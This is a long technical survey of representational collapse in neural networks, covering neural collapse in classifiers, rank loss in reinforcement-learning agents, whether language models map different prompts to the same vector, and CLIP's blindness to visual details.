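Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, showed that under such a model with weight decay, which penalises large weights, the evenly spaced arrangements are the only global minima. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss falls in some direction, so there are no other local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

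A real network produces all its representations with the same weights, so they cannot be chosen independently. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) took this constraint into account for two widely used types of network. They proved that when the classes are equally common and training penalises large weights, the best possible solutions come closer to full collapse as the network gets deeper. Their experiments also found more collapse in deeper networks. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the best solutions.

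### The cost for finer classes

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an example of the harm full collapse would do. Suppose an encoder learns from ten kinds of image with only two labels, "animal" and "object". If it collapses completely on new images as well, it maps each image to one of two vectors. A classifier naming the original ten classes from these vectors can give only two answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent.

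In practice, collapse is much weaker on new images. Hui and colleagues trained several networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They measured collapse as the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means, which is zero for a fully collapsed encoder. This ratio usually became very small on the training images but never became negligible on the test images. AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about a follow-up paper by Han, Papyan and Donoho, reports that collapse also occurs on test data, but much more slowly than on training data. The two accounts may be compatible, because Hui and colleagues stopped training after 80,000 steps.

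Partial collapse may still lower a network's accuracy when it is later fine-tuned on finer classes. Hui and colleagues trained one network to separate odd from even digits and another to separate animals from objects. They saved copies at different stages of training and fine-tuned each copy on the original, finer classes. The more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy. The copies also differed in how long they had trained, so collapse may not account for the whole difference.

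In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) varied the loss instead. They trained networks on ImageNet with nine losses, then classified other datasets both by fitting a linear classifier to the frozen representation and by fine-tuning the whole network. The table shows the percentage accuracy for four of the losses. The classes are car models in the Cars dataset and cat and dog breeds in Pets.

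| Training loss | ImageNet | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 77.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

Cosine softmax, which uses only the angles between representations and class weights, raised accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 23.6 on Cars. Kornblith and colleagues found that every loss that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more strongly, apparently by reducing the variation within them. Accuracy fell much less on Pets than on Cars, perhaps because ImageNet's labels distinguish many breeds of dog but few models of car.

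Fine-tuning removed the difference on Cars. The choice of loss had mainly affected the last third of the network, and the earlier layers were very similar across losses. The details needed to recognise a car model had therefore probably survived in the earlier layers, where fine-tuning could use them but a linear classifier on the last layer could not.

Some detail can survive in the last layer too. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until convergence. The representations appeared to collapse, but clustering them without labels could still recover the original ten classes.

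A low variance ratio is compatible with this result. Suppose two coarse classes have means at +5 and −5 on one axis, and each contains two finer classes at +0.01 and −0.01 on another. The variance is 0.0001 within the coarse classes and 25 between them, a ratio of 0.000004. The finer classes still have different vectors, so these are at most near-collisions, unlike the exact collisions that cause the 20 per cent ceiling.

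### Where collapse is harmless or useful

Merging the examples of a class does no harm if later users need only the same classes, and it can help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs, which are easier to spot when the known classes form tight, well-separated clusters. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four other datasets. Layers with more collapse tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) and worse for learning to classify them (−0.60). Layers also differ in other ways, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of collapse.

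Harun and colleagues therefore use different layers for the two purposes. A projector with fixed, evenly spaced directions encourages collapse near the output, and a regulariser discourages it in the encoder. With z̄ₙ for the representation of input n, rescaled to length 1, the regulariser is

L_reg = −(1/N) Σₙ ln min_{i≠n} ‖z̄ₙ − z̄ᵢ‖.

An input adds 0.69 to the sum if its nearest neighbour in the batch is at a distance of 0.5, and 4.6 if the distance is 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as two vectors approach each other. VICReg's variance and covariance terms allow exact collisions, but this term directly penalises collisions between inputs in the same batch. It also pushes apart inputs that differ only in irrelevant detail.

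*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) suggests a way for one representation to serve both needs. For classifiers that learn from only a few examples per class, it measures collapse only along the directions that separate the classes. For example, an encoder could give all cats the same first coordinate and record the breed in the second. A classifier for cats and dogs would use the first coordinate, and the second would still distinguish the breeds. The paper also cites evidence that pretrained models transfer better when they show more collapse on the new task's own classes. This is consistent with the losses on Cars, where the encoder had reduced variation within classes broader than those in the new task.

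### Fine-tuning a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model has representations that are useful for many tasks. Fine-tuning changes them to suit one task, such as deciding whether a review is positive. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) defines representational collapse as the loss of generally useful representations during fine-tuning. This definition concerns usefulness on other tasks, so a model can meet it without collisions or low effective rank.

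They measured collapse by probing. After fine-tuning a model on one task, they froze its representations and trained a linear layer on them for a different task. A low score meant that a linear layer could no longer extract what the other task needed from the representations. They also fine-tuned models on several tasks in succession to see whether the damage accumulated.

Their remedy draws on the idea of a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move a model from its previous behaviour. The method, R3F, adds a penalty to the task loss:

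L = L_task + λ [ KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ].

Here p is the model's output distribution for an input, q is its output distribution for the same input with small random noise added to the word vectors, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. A variant, R4F, also limits how strongly the final layer can magnify differences between representations. In the probing tests, models fine-tuned with these methods kept more transferable representations than models fine-tuned the standard way.

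The penalty does not require the model to keep different inputs apart, since a model that gave every input the same output would have p = q and zero penalty. It can protect against collapse only indirectly, by discouraging unnecessary changes to the pretrained representations. The probing results are the evidence that this happens.

More recent work suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not usually reach neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured the variance ratio during training in BERT, a pretrained text encoder, on one dataset of online comments and one of sentence pairs, and in an image network on two photograph datasets. It found no strong evidence of neural collapse on any of the four within the usual number of training steps. This does not rule out representational collapse in Aghajanyan and colleagues' sense, because a model can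 lose information that other tasks need while the embeddings within each class are still widely spread.

There is some evidence that training on labels leaves fewer directions in use. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training objectives for encoders of medical records and clinical text, using the same architecture throughout. The effective rank was 38.2 after training on labels, 47.9 after contrastive training (which uses negatives) and 51.6 after training to reconstruct hidden parts of the input. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because these figures do not compare one pretrained model before and after fine-tuning.

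### Shifting targets in value networks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards it receives while acting. A value network estimates how much reward will follow from a state s. As in a reward model, an encoder produces a representation φ(s) and a final layer turns it into a number. The training target usually includes the network's own earlier estimate:

y = r + γV_old(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ, a number of at most 1, discounts later rewards. The targets change as the estimates change, and the states in the training data change as the agent's behaviour does.

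The distinctions the network must represent therefore change too. Suppose an agent in a maze has never found the exit and has received no reward. The correct value under its current behaviour is zero everywhere, so the network can merge all the states without making its value predictions less accurate. Once the agent finds the exit, states near it need higher values than states far away, and an encoder that has merged them must learn to separate them again.

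Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the feature rank of value networks, roughly the number of directions in use in the last hidden layer, fell during training. Taking more gradient steps per unit of new experience made the decline worse. They attribute the decline to the network repeatedly fitting targets derived from its own imperfect fits, which makes the directions it fits poorly relatively weaker each time.

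Suppose, for example, that in each round the target along a direction is 1 (from the reward) plus the previous estimate, and that the network recovers 90 per cent of the target along a strong direction and 50 per cent along a weak one. After the first round the estimates are 0.9 and 0.5, so the weak direction is 56 per cent as large as the strong one. After many rounds the estimates settle at 9 and 1, and the ratio falls to 11 per cent. A direction that contributes so little to the values can easily drop out of the features, especially since gradient descent in layered networks already favours a few strong directions.

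### Rank loss in policy networks

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, looked for the same decline in agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a policy network, which gives each action a a probability π(a|s) in state s, alongside a value network. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, π_old, and then makes several passes over the batch. Each pass tries to increase

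E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A ) ],  ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

The advantage A estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. The clip function keeps the ratio ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage starts with a probability of 0.5. Once its probability reaches 0.6, this example no longer contributes a gradient. PPO uses clipping as an approximate trust region, intended to keep the new policy close to the old one.

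The agents played six Atari games and controlled four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a half-cheetah, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each of the four MuJoCo tasks had two versions that differed in the network's activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit. Moalla and colleagues ran five random seeds for each setting and tracked four measures of the policy network:

- feature rank, the smallest number of directions that hold 99 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer;
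- the number of dead neurons, units whose output is zero or nearly constant across a whole batch;
- the size of the last hidden layer's values before the activation function;
- capacity loss, the error that remains after the network has trained for a fixed time to imitate a randomly initialised network.

The values before the activation function grew in every Atari game and MuJoCo task. Feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight MuJoCo versions. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four tasks. Making more passes over each batch sped up the decline. The policy could collapse while the value network still had a high rank, so a failing value network does not explain every case.

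In the worst cases, the representation collapsed completely: nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer were dead, so the layer's output was zero whatever the agent saw. The final layer's output then depended only on its constant terms, and the policy gave the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Entropy, a common measure of how varied an agent's actions are, was high in these policies, so monitoring entropy alone would not have revealed the problem. Capacity loss also rose sharply, and the agents did not recover.

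### How collapse weakens the trust region

Clipping stops an example from changing the policy in its own state once the ratio reaches the limit, but updates from other states can still change the policy there. This matters little if the states have very different representations. Moalla and colleagues analyse a small case in which the representations of two states, φ(x) and φ(y), have one coordinate each and φ(y) is a multiple of φ(x).

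Suppose φ(x) = 1 and φ(y) = 2, and there are two actions, each with a starting probability of 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states. If d is the final layer's weight for the first action minus its weight for the second, the first action has probability σ(d) in x and σ(2d) in y, where σ is the logistic function. With ε = 0.2, the example from y stops contributing when the first action's probability there reaches 0.6, at d of about 0.20. The example from x continues to raise d until the probability in x also reaches 0.6, at d = 0.41. By then the probability in y is 0.69, which is 1.38 times its starting value and above the limit of 1.2. If φ(y) were negative, raising the first action's probability in one state would lower it in the other.

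The full-sized networks behaved similarly near collapse. When feature rank was very low or many neurons were dead, the ratios below the clipping range fell much further below it. While the representation was still rich, Moalla and colleagues found no significant correlation between its quality and the ratios. Clipping's failure therefore helps explain how a collapse accelerates and why PPO does not stop it, but it does not explain what starts the decline, which Moalla and colleagues leave open.

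### Proximal Feature Optimization

Moalla and colleagues extend the trust region to the network's internal values. Their method, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds the penalty

L_PFO = E Σₜ ‖h(sₜ) − h_old(sₜ)‖²,

where h(s) is the last hidden layer's vector for state s before the activation function, and h_old(s) is the same vector under the policy that collected the batch. A second version applies the penalty to earlier hidden layers as well. The penalty acts before the activation function because a dead neuron passes back little or no gradient.

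Moalla and colleagues tested PFO in the games and tasks where collapse had been most severe. In the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame, it increased feature rank, reduced capacity loss and the number of dead neurons, and kept the action probabilities closer to the clipping range. None of the PFO runs in these games collapsed, and the best scores rose slightly. They set the penalty's strength only to the nearest power of ten, so the benefit did not depend on careful tuning.

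Other remedies were less consistent. Letting the policy and value networks share an encoder helped in Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, but in Gravitar, where they are rare, the shared representation collapsed completely. Randomly hiding 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. This fits the maze example, since rare rewards give a value network little training signal for distinguishing states. Changing how the optimiser uses past gradients improved feature rank in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse.

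PFO limits how fast the features change but does not require any two states to have different representations. If the old and new networks both give two states the same vector, the penalty for those states can be zero. The networks in these experiments were small and had no normalisation layers, weight decay or memory, so the results may not carry over to large language models trained with PPO.

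## Whether language models merge different prompts

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position. Reward models usually compute their scores from the vector at that position too.

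*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that the last-token vectors of certain different prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely have different last-token vectors. The two results are compatible because vectors can differ by an amount too small to be of any use.

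### How long prompts grow alike

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. To get the weights, it computes a relevance score for each of these positions, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. A skip connection then adds the position's own vector to the average, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately.

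Barbero and colleagues compare a prompt of n tokens with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token, such as 1111 and 11111. With vₙ and v*ₙ₊₁ for the two last-token vectors in the final layer, they prove that for any ε > 0

‖vₙ − v*ₙ₊₁‖₁ < ε

once n is large enough. In the first layer, both last positions start from the same vector because they hold the same token, so the skip connection adds no difference. The extra token's share of the attention tends to zero as the prompt grows, and the shares of the other tokens become nearly the same in both prompts. The first layer's outputs are therefore nearly equal, and the argument repeats for each later layer.

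The proof assumes that the relevance scores are bounded, so attention cannot stay focused on one token as the prompt grows. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others, it receives 99.5 per cent of the attention among 100 other tokens, but only 2.2 per cent among a million. The proof also assumes that the influence of positional encodings, which mark each token's position, fades to zero with distance. Barbero and colleagues concede that rotary encodings, a widely used kind, may not always satisfy this assumption. In their simulations of a single untrained layer, the vectors converged under all four positional schemes they tried.

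The theorem also depends on the repeated last token, because skip connections can keep the vectors of two prompts apart if the prompts end in different tokens. It does not give the prompt length at which the difference becomes too small to use.

Barbero and colleagues compared the vectors that Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, produced for two prompts. Each prompt asked the model to count the ones in a string of ones, and the second string was a digit longer than the first. At about 50 digits, the difference between the final vectors was close to the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits were random. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well separated.

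### Counting and copying

Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model in 2024. They gave it a string of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. The model began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. It also did better when the prompt warned that the answer was not necessarily a 1, or when the string alternated between ones and zeros.

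In the counting tests, the model had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a string of ones or a random string, or count how often a word appeared. Errors grew quickly with input length, whether the model answered directly or worked step by step. For long inputs, its most common answer was 100, which suggests that it was estimating instead of counting.

These failures fit the theorem but do not confirm it. The researchers did not examine Gemini's internal vectors. Most prompts had instructions after the digits, so they did not end in a repeated digit as the theorem requires. The tests are from 2024, so they do not show how well newer models count.

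Barbero and colleagues offer over-squashing as a second explanation for the copying results. Information from an early token can reach the last position by many routes because every later position can pass it on. In a three-layer model with five tokens, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position but only one from the last token. They derive an upper limit on how strongly a token can affect the final vector by adding up the attention weights along these routes. Because this is only an upper limit, and the derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, it does not show that a late token's influence is small. A model can also learn to attend more to recent tokens.

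*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the problem affects every step of a longer answer, since the model generates each new token from the vector at the current last position.

### Why exact collisions have probability zero

Nikolaou and colleagues treat the model as a function of its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. For two prompts s and s′ with last-token vectors r(s;θ) and r(s′;θ), they define

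h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h(θ) = 0.

Every part of the model that Nikolaou and colleagues consider is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. This includes attention, normalisation and the smooth activation functions in all 18 modern models they surveyed. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is one too. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume (measure zero). For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and represents one prompt by a² and the other by b. The two representations are equal only on the curve b = a², which has no area, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution land on it with probability zero.

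It remains to show that h is not zero everywhere, which requires only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different final vectors. If the prompts differ at the last position, the parameters can make the final vector depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ only at earlier positions, an attention head can put almost all its weight on the first position where they differ and copy the token there into the final vector.

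This step can fail for other architectures. Barbero and colleagues show that a transformer with no positional encodings, in which every token can attend to every other, represents 10 and 1100 identically because the two strings have the same proportions of ones and zeros. This holds at every parameter setting, so h is zero everywhere for such a model.

Training could in principle move the parameters onto the collision set, but Nikolaou and colleagues prove that gradient descent almost surely does not do this in any finite number of steps if the step sizes are between 0 and 1. Such a step can stretch or shrink a region of parameter space, but it does not reduce a region with positive volume to one with zero volume. For example, with a single parameter θ and the loss θ²/2, a step of size η changes θ to (1 − η)θ. At η = 0.5, an interval of starting values shrinks to half its length, but a continuous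 distribution over it stays continuous. At η = 1, every starting value lands on zero.

The result is stated for plain gradient descent, on small batches as well as on the full dataset, but language models usually train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which have a different update rule. The result also gives no minimum distance between two vectors.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The table shows the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

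| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a second search, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one token at a time. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and they again found no collisions.

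The vectors also differed when the correct next token was the same. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different passages before an unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, whose next word is always "dog". The smallest distance between any two final-layer vectors was 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama. The last-token vector therefore kept some information about text that did not affect the next word.

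The closest prompts in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most differing only in blank lines at the end. Merging these would usually do no harm. But the search used mainly natural text, and the follow-up tests did not include long runs of a repeated token, where Barbero and colleagues found the smallest differences. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between prompts levelled off instead of shrinking as prompts got longer, but this test compared different texts, not copies of one prompt with an extra token.

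### Recovering the prompt

If different prompts have different vectors, an algorithm could in principle work out the prompt from the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with SipIt, which needs access to the model and to the vector at every position in one layer.

SipIt starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials. A gradient-based search usually finds the right token much sooner.

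SipIt recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered every 10-token prompt from 4-bit versions of Mistral and Llama, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary for each token. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that storing these vectors is in effect storing the user's text.

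SipIt recovers text using a separate vector for each token, and each token feeds directly into its own vector. Recovering the text from the last vector alone would be much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work. A reward model's score head usually receives only the last vector, so SipIt's success does not show that a score head could use every difference between prompts.

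SipIt's guarantee also requires errors to be smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors. An error of 0.04 is harmless if those vectors are 0.1 apart, but could lead to the wrong token if they are 0.001 apart.

### Different vectors that are too close to use

A simple example satisfies both theorems. Suppose a prompt contains n ones and a single zero, and an attention head gives every token the same weight. Its output is the average, n/(n+1). Adding another one changes the average by

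(n+1)/(n+2) − n/(n+1) = 1/((n+1)(n+2)).

This gap is never zero, so in exact arithmetic the average determines n. But the gap shrinks towards zero as n grows. At n = 100, a score head would need a weight of 10,302 to turn it into a one-point difference in score.

Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039, apart. The gap between consecutive averages is 1/240, or 0.0042, at n = 14, and falls below that spacing at n = 15, where it is 1/272, or 0.0037. Two averages this close may still round to different numbers. The first pair to round to the same number is n = 18 and n = 19, which both become 243/256. From n = 511 on, every average rounds to exactly 1. In the 32-bit format, the gap stays above the spacing until n = 4,095.

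A real model has many heads and thousands of coordinates, so a difference that disappears in one place may survive in another. But a vector of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2⁶⁷⁸⁶³ prompts of 4,000 tokens. Some of those prompts must therefore have exactly the same stored vector, whatever the parameters are. This does not contradict the collision tests, because a sample of 100,000 prompts is far too small to find such cases by chance.

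The injectivity theorem does not cover quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it faster. Rounding jumps from one value to the next, so it is not real-analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues name quantisation as one way collisions can arise. Computers also round numbers in ordinary arithmetic, so the theorem strictly applies only to an idealised model without rounding. For actual models, the evidence comes from the collision tests.

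Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights and found no collisions. They report that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance between prompts, but in their figures it rose by a factor of only 1.8 for 4-bit Llama and 1.5 for 4-bit Mistral. Barbero and colleagues expect lower precision to make prompts indistinguishable at shorter lengths. The tests on quantised weights do not settle this, because they used mostly unrelated prompts and the prediction concerns long prompts that are almost the same.

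The tests also count vectors as different when they are too close to tell apart in practice. With the tests' relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵, coordinates of 1.000 and 1.001 are different, but both round to 1 in bfloat16. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe trained on the vectors fails, the information is still there. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but in practice the difference may be too small for the probe to learn from, or may be lost in rounding.

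### When tokens within one prompt converge

A related result concerns the vectors of different tokens in the same prompt. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, without skip connections or MLPs. They proved that under a limit on the size of the weights, and if the tokens start out similar enough, the vectors at all positions approach one another extremely fast as layers are added. This is known as rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has a rank of 1. If R₀ measures how far the tokens' vectors initially are from being identical, and R_L does the same after L layers, then

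R_L ≤ (4βH/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · R₀^(3^L),

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the size of the vectors used to compute relevance scores, and β is a limit on the weights. If the expression in the first bracket is 1 and R₀ is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three. The convergence speeds up because tokens with similar vectors have similar relevance scores, so attention mixes them more evenly.

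Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, connect rank collapse to the collapse of prompts. In a decoder-only model, later tokens do not affect earlier positions, so the last vector of the prompt 1111 is the same as the fourth vector of 11111. Comparing the last vectors of the two prompts is therefore the same as comparing the last two vectors of 11111. Under rank collapse, all the vectors within a prompt are nearly equal, so the two prompts have nearly the same representation. The reverse does not hold, since the last two vectors can be close while the others are far apart. Rank collapse comes from the depth of the model, whereas the collapse of prompts in the 2024 theorem comes from the length of the prompt.

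Real transformers have parts that counteract rank collapse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas found in experiments that skip connections were crucial to preventing it, although they proved only that, with skip connections, some parameter settings preserve the differences between tokens. MLPs can slow the collapse by magnifying these differences, but this also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, does not help in their analysis.

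Suppose attention replaces each of two tokens' values with 75 per cent of its own value and 25 per cent of the other's. The gap between them halves at every layer, so after ten layers it is 0.1 per cent of its starting size. With a skip connection, the layer adds this weighted average to the old value. The mean then doubles at each layer while the gap grows by 50 per cent, so after ten layers the gap relative to the mean is 5.6 per cent of its starting value. In this example, the skip connection greatly slows the mixing but does not stop it.

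Attention sinks slow it further. A sink is a token, usually the first in the prompt, that receives most of a head's attention although it carries little meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues examined a head of Gemma 7B in which the first token also contributed a very small vector to the average, so attending to it left the other tokens almost unchanged. If the two tokens in the example give 90 per cent of their attention to a sink that contributes nothing, the relative gap after ten layers is still 63 per cent of its starting value.

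If sinks exist to prevent too much mixing, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46 per cent of heads in the 8B model gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. These models differ in width as well as depth. The researchers also trained small models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of data the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on texts of 128 tokens and much stronger in those trained on longer texts.

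Removing the sink gives more direct evidence, but the result is harder to interpret. In one small model trained with a special marker at the start of every text, leaving out the marker almost eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss could have risen because of excessive mixing or because the model was never trained on text without the marker.

Attention sinks help keep token vectors distinct within a prompt, but they can also make the vectors of different prompts more similar. When Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors changed much less with the sink than without it. This is useful when the two words mean nearly the same thing, but if the new word reverses the meaning, the vectors at later positions need to reflect the difference.

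## Pretrained embeddings that miss differences in meaning

An encoder can spread its vectors over many directions and still place inputs with different meanings close together, because nothing in its training required it to separate them. For example, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Contrastive training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. For a photograph captioned "a dog on a beach", the image encoder needs to record the dog and the beach. It needs to record which way the dog faces only if captions mention it, and they rarely do. The embeddings can still have a high effective rank, since photographs differ in many ways that captions do mention.

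### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP fails to tell apart. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. To check that the images looked different, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They called a pair "CLIP-blind" if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so the two CLIP embeddings in a pair can still differ.

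The researchers then sorted the details that CLIP had missed, with GPT-4's help, into nine patterns: orientation, the presence of specific features, state, quantity, position, colour, physical structure, text and viewpoint. For each pattern they assembled 15 pairs of images with a short description of each image. A model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images to the right descriptions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that CLIP and later encoders of the same type got right.

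| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Orientation | State | Colour | All nine patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | 428 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H | 986 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| SigLIP | 877 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 37.8 |
| DFN ViT-H | 986 | 20.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| EVA02 | 5,045 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that more data and larger networks help only with colour and state. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that one pair changes the figure for a single pattern by 6.67 points, so these figures are rough. The comparison also favours the newer encoders, because the original pairs were ones on which OpenAI's model did badly.

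### Multimodal models built on CLIP

Many multimodal models answer questions about images by passing the output of a CLIP encoder to a language model. Tong and colleagues wrote 300 simple questions about 150 CLIP-blind pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and counted a pair as correct only if a model answered both questions correctly. Human participants answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Guessing would get 25 per cent of the pairs right, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built on CLIP, scored 24.7 per cent, and its predecessor LLaVA scored 5.5 per cent.

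Near-identical representations can lower a model's score below chance. If the model receives the same vector for both images, it gives the same answer to a question about either one. When the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one right and earns no credit for the pair.

The patterns that were hard for CLIP were also hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which are both built on CLIP, with correlations above 0.7 across the nine patterns. Tong and colleagues tested the encoder's role more directly by replacing 75 per cent of the CLIP features in LLaVA with DINOv2 features. LLaVA's score on the pairs rose from 5.5 to 18.7, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Supplying both sets of features side by side raised the pair score to 16.7 without that loss. The same change to LLaVA-1.5 raised its pair score only from 24.7 to 28.0.

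So the encoder is probably only part of the problem. The selection rule ensured that DINOv2 separated the images in each pair, yet LLaVA-1.5 with DINOv2 features still failed on most pairs. LLaVA also receives hundreds of vectors per image, one for each small region. These may contain a detail that is missing from CLIP's overall image vector, but the language model may not have learned to use it. These results are from late 2023 and do not describe current multimodal models.

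### Attempts to improve image encoders

Later work has made modest progress on the image–description pairs. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP encoders to arrange images more as DINOv2 does, which raised their scores by 2.2 to 3.0 points. The encoder with the smallest gain still got most pairs wrong, and one that gained 3.0 points rose from 12.6 to only 15.6 per cent. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports a higher average than both the original CLIP and an earlier fine-tuning method. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trained CLIP on edited images and long captions, which reward encoding details, and LLaVA-1.5 answered more of the paired questions correctly with the new encoder.

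A newer test, *Same Space or Not* (2026), has 1,000 questions. Each shows four views, one of which contradicts the others, for example because an object has moved or disappeared. An encoder's answer is the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three. Nine versions of CLIP scored between 19.0 and 21.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When two objects had swapped places, none scored above 10 per cent. This is probably because an ordinary change of viewpoint moves the embedding more than the contradiction does. Raw similarity is a poor guide to such changes, but a trained head might still detect them from the same embeddings.

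### Changing an image while its scores stay fixed

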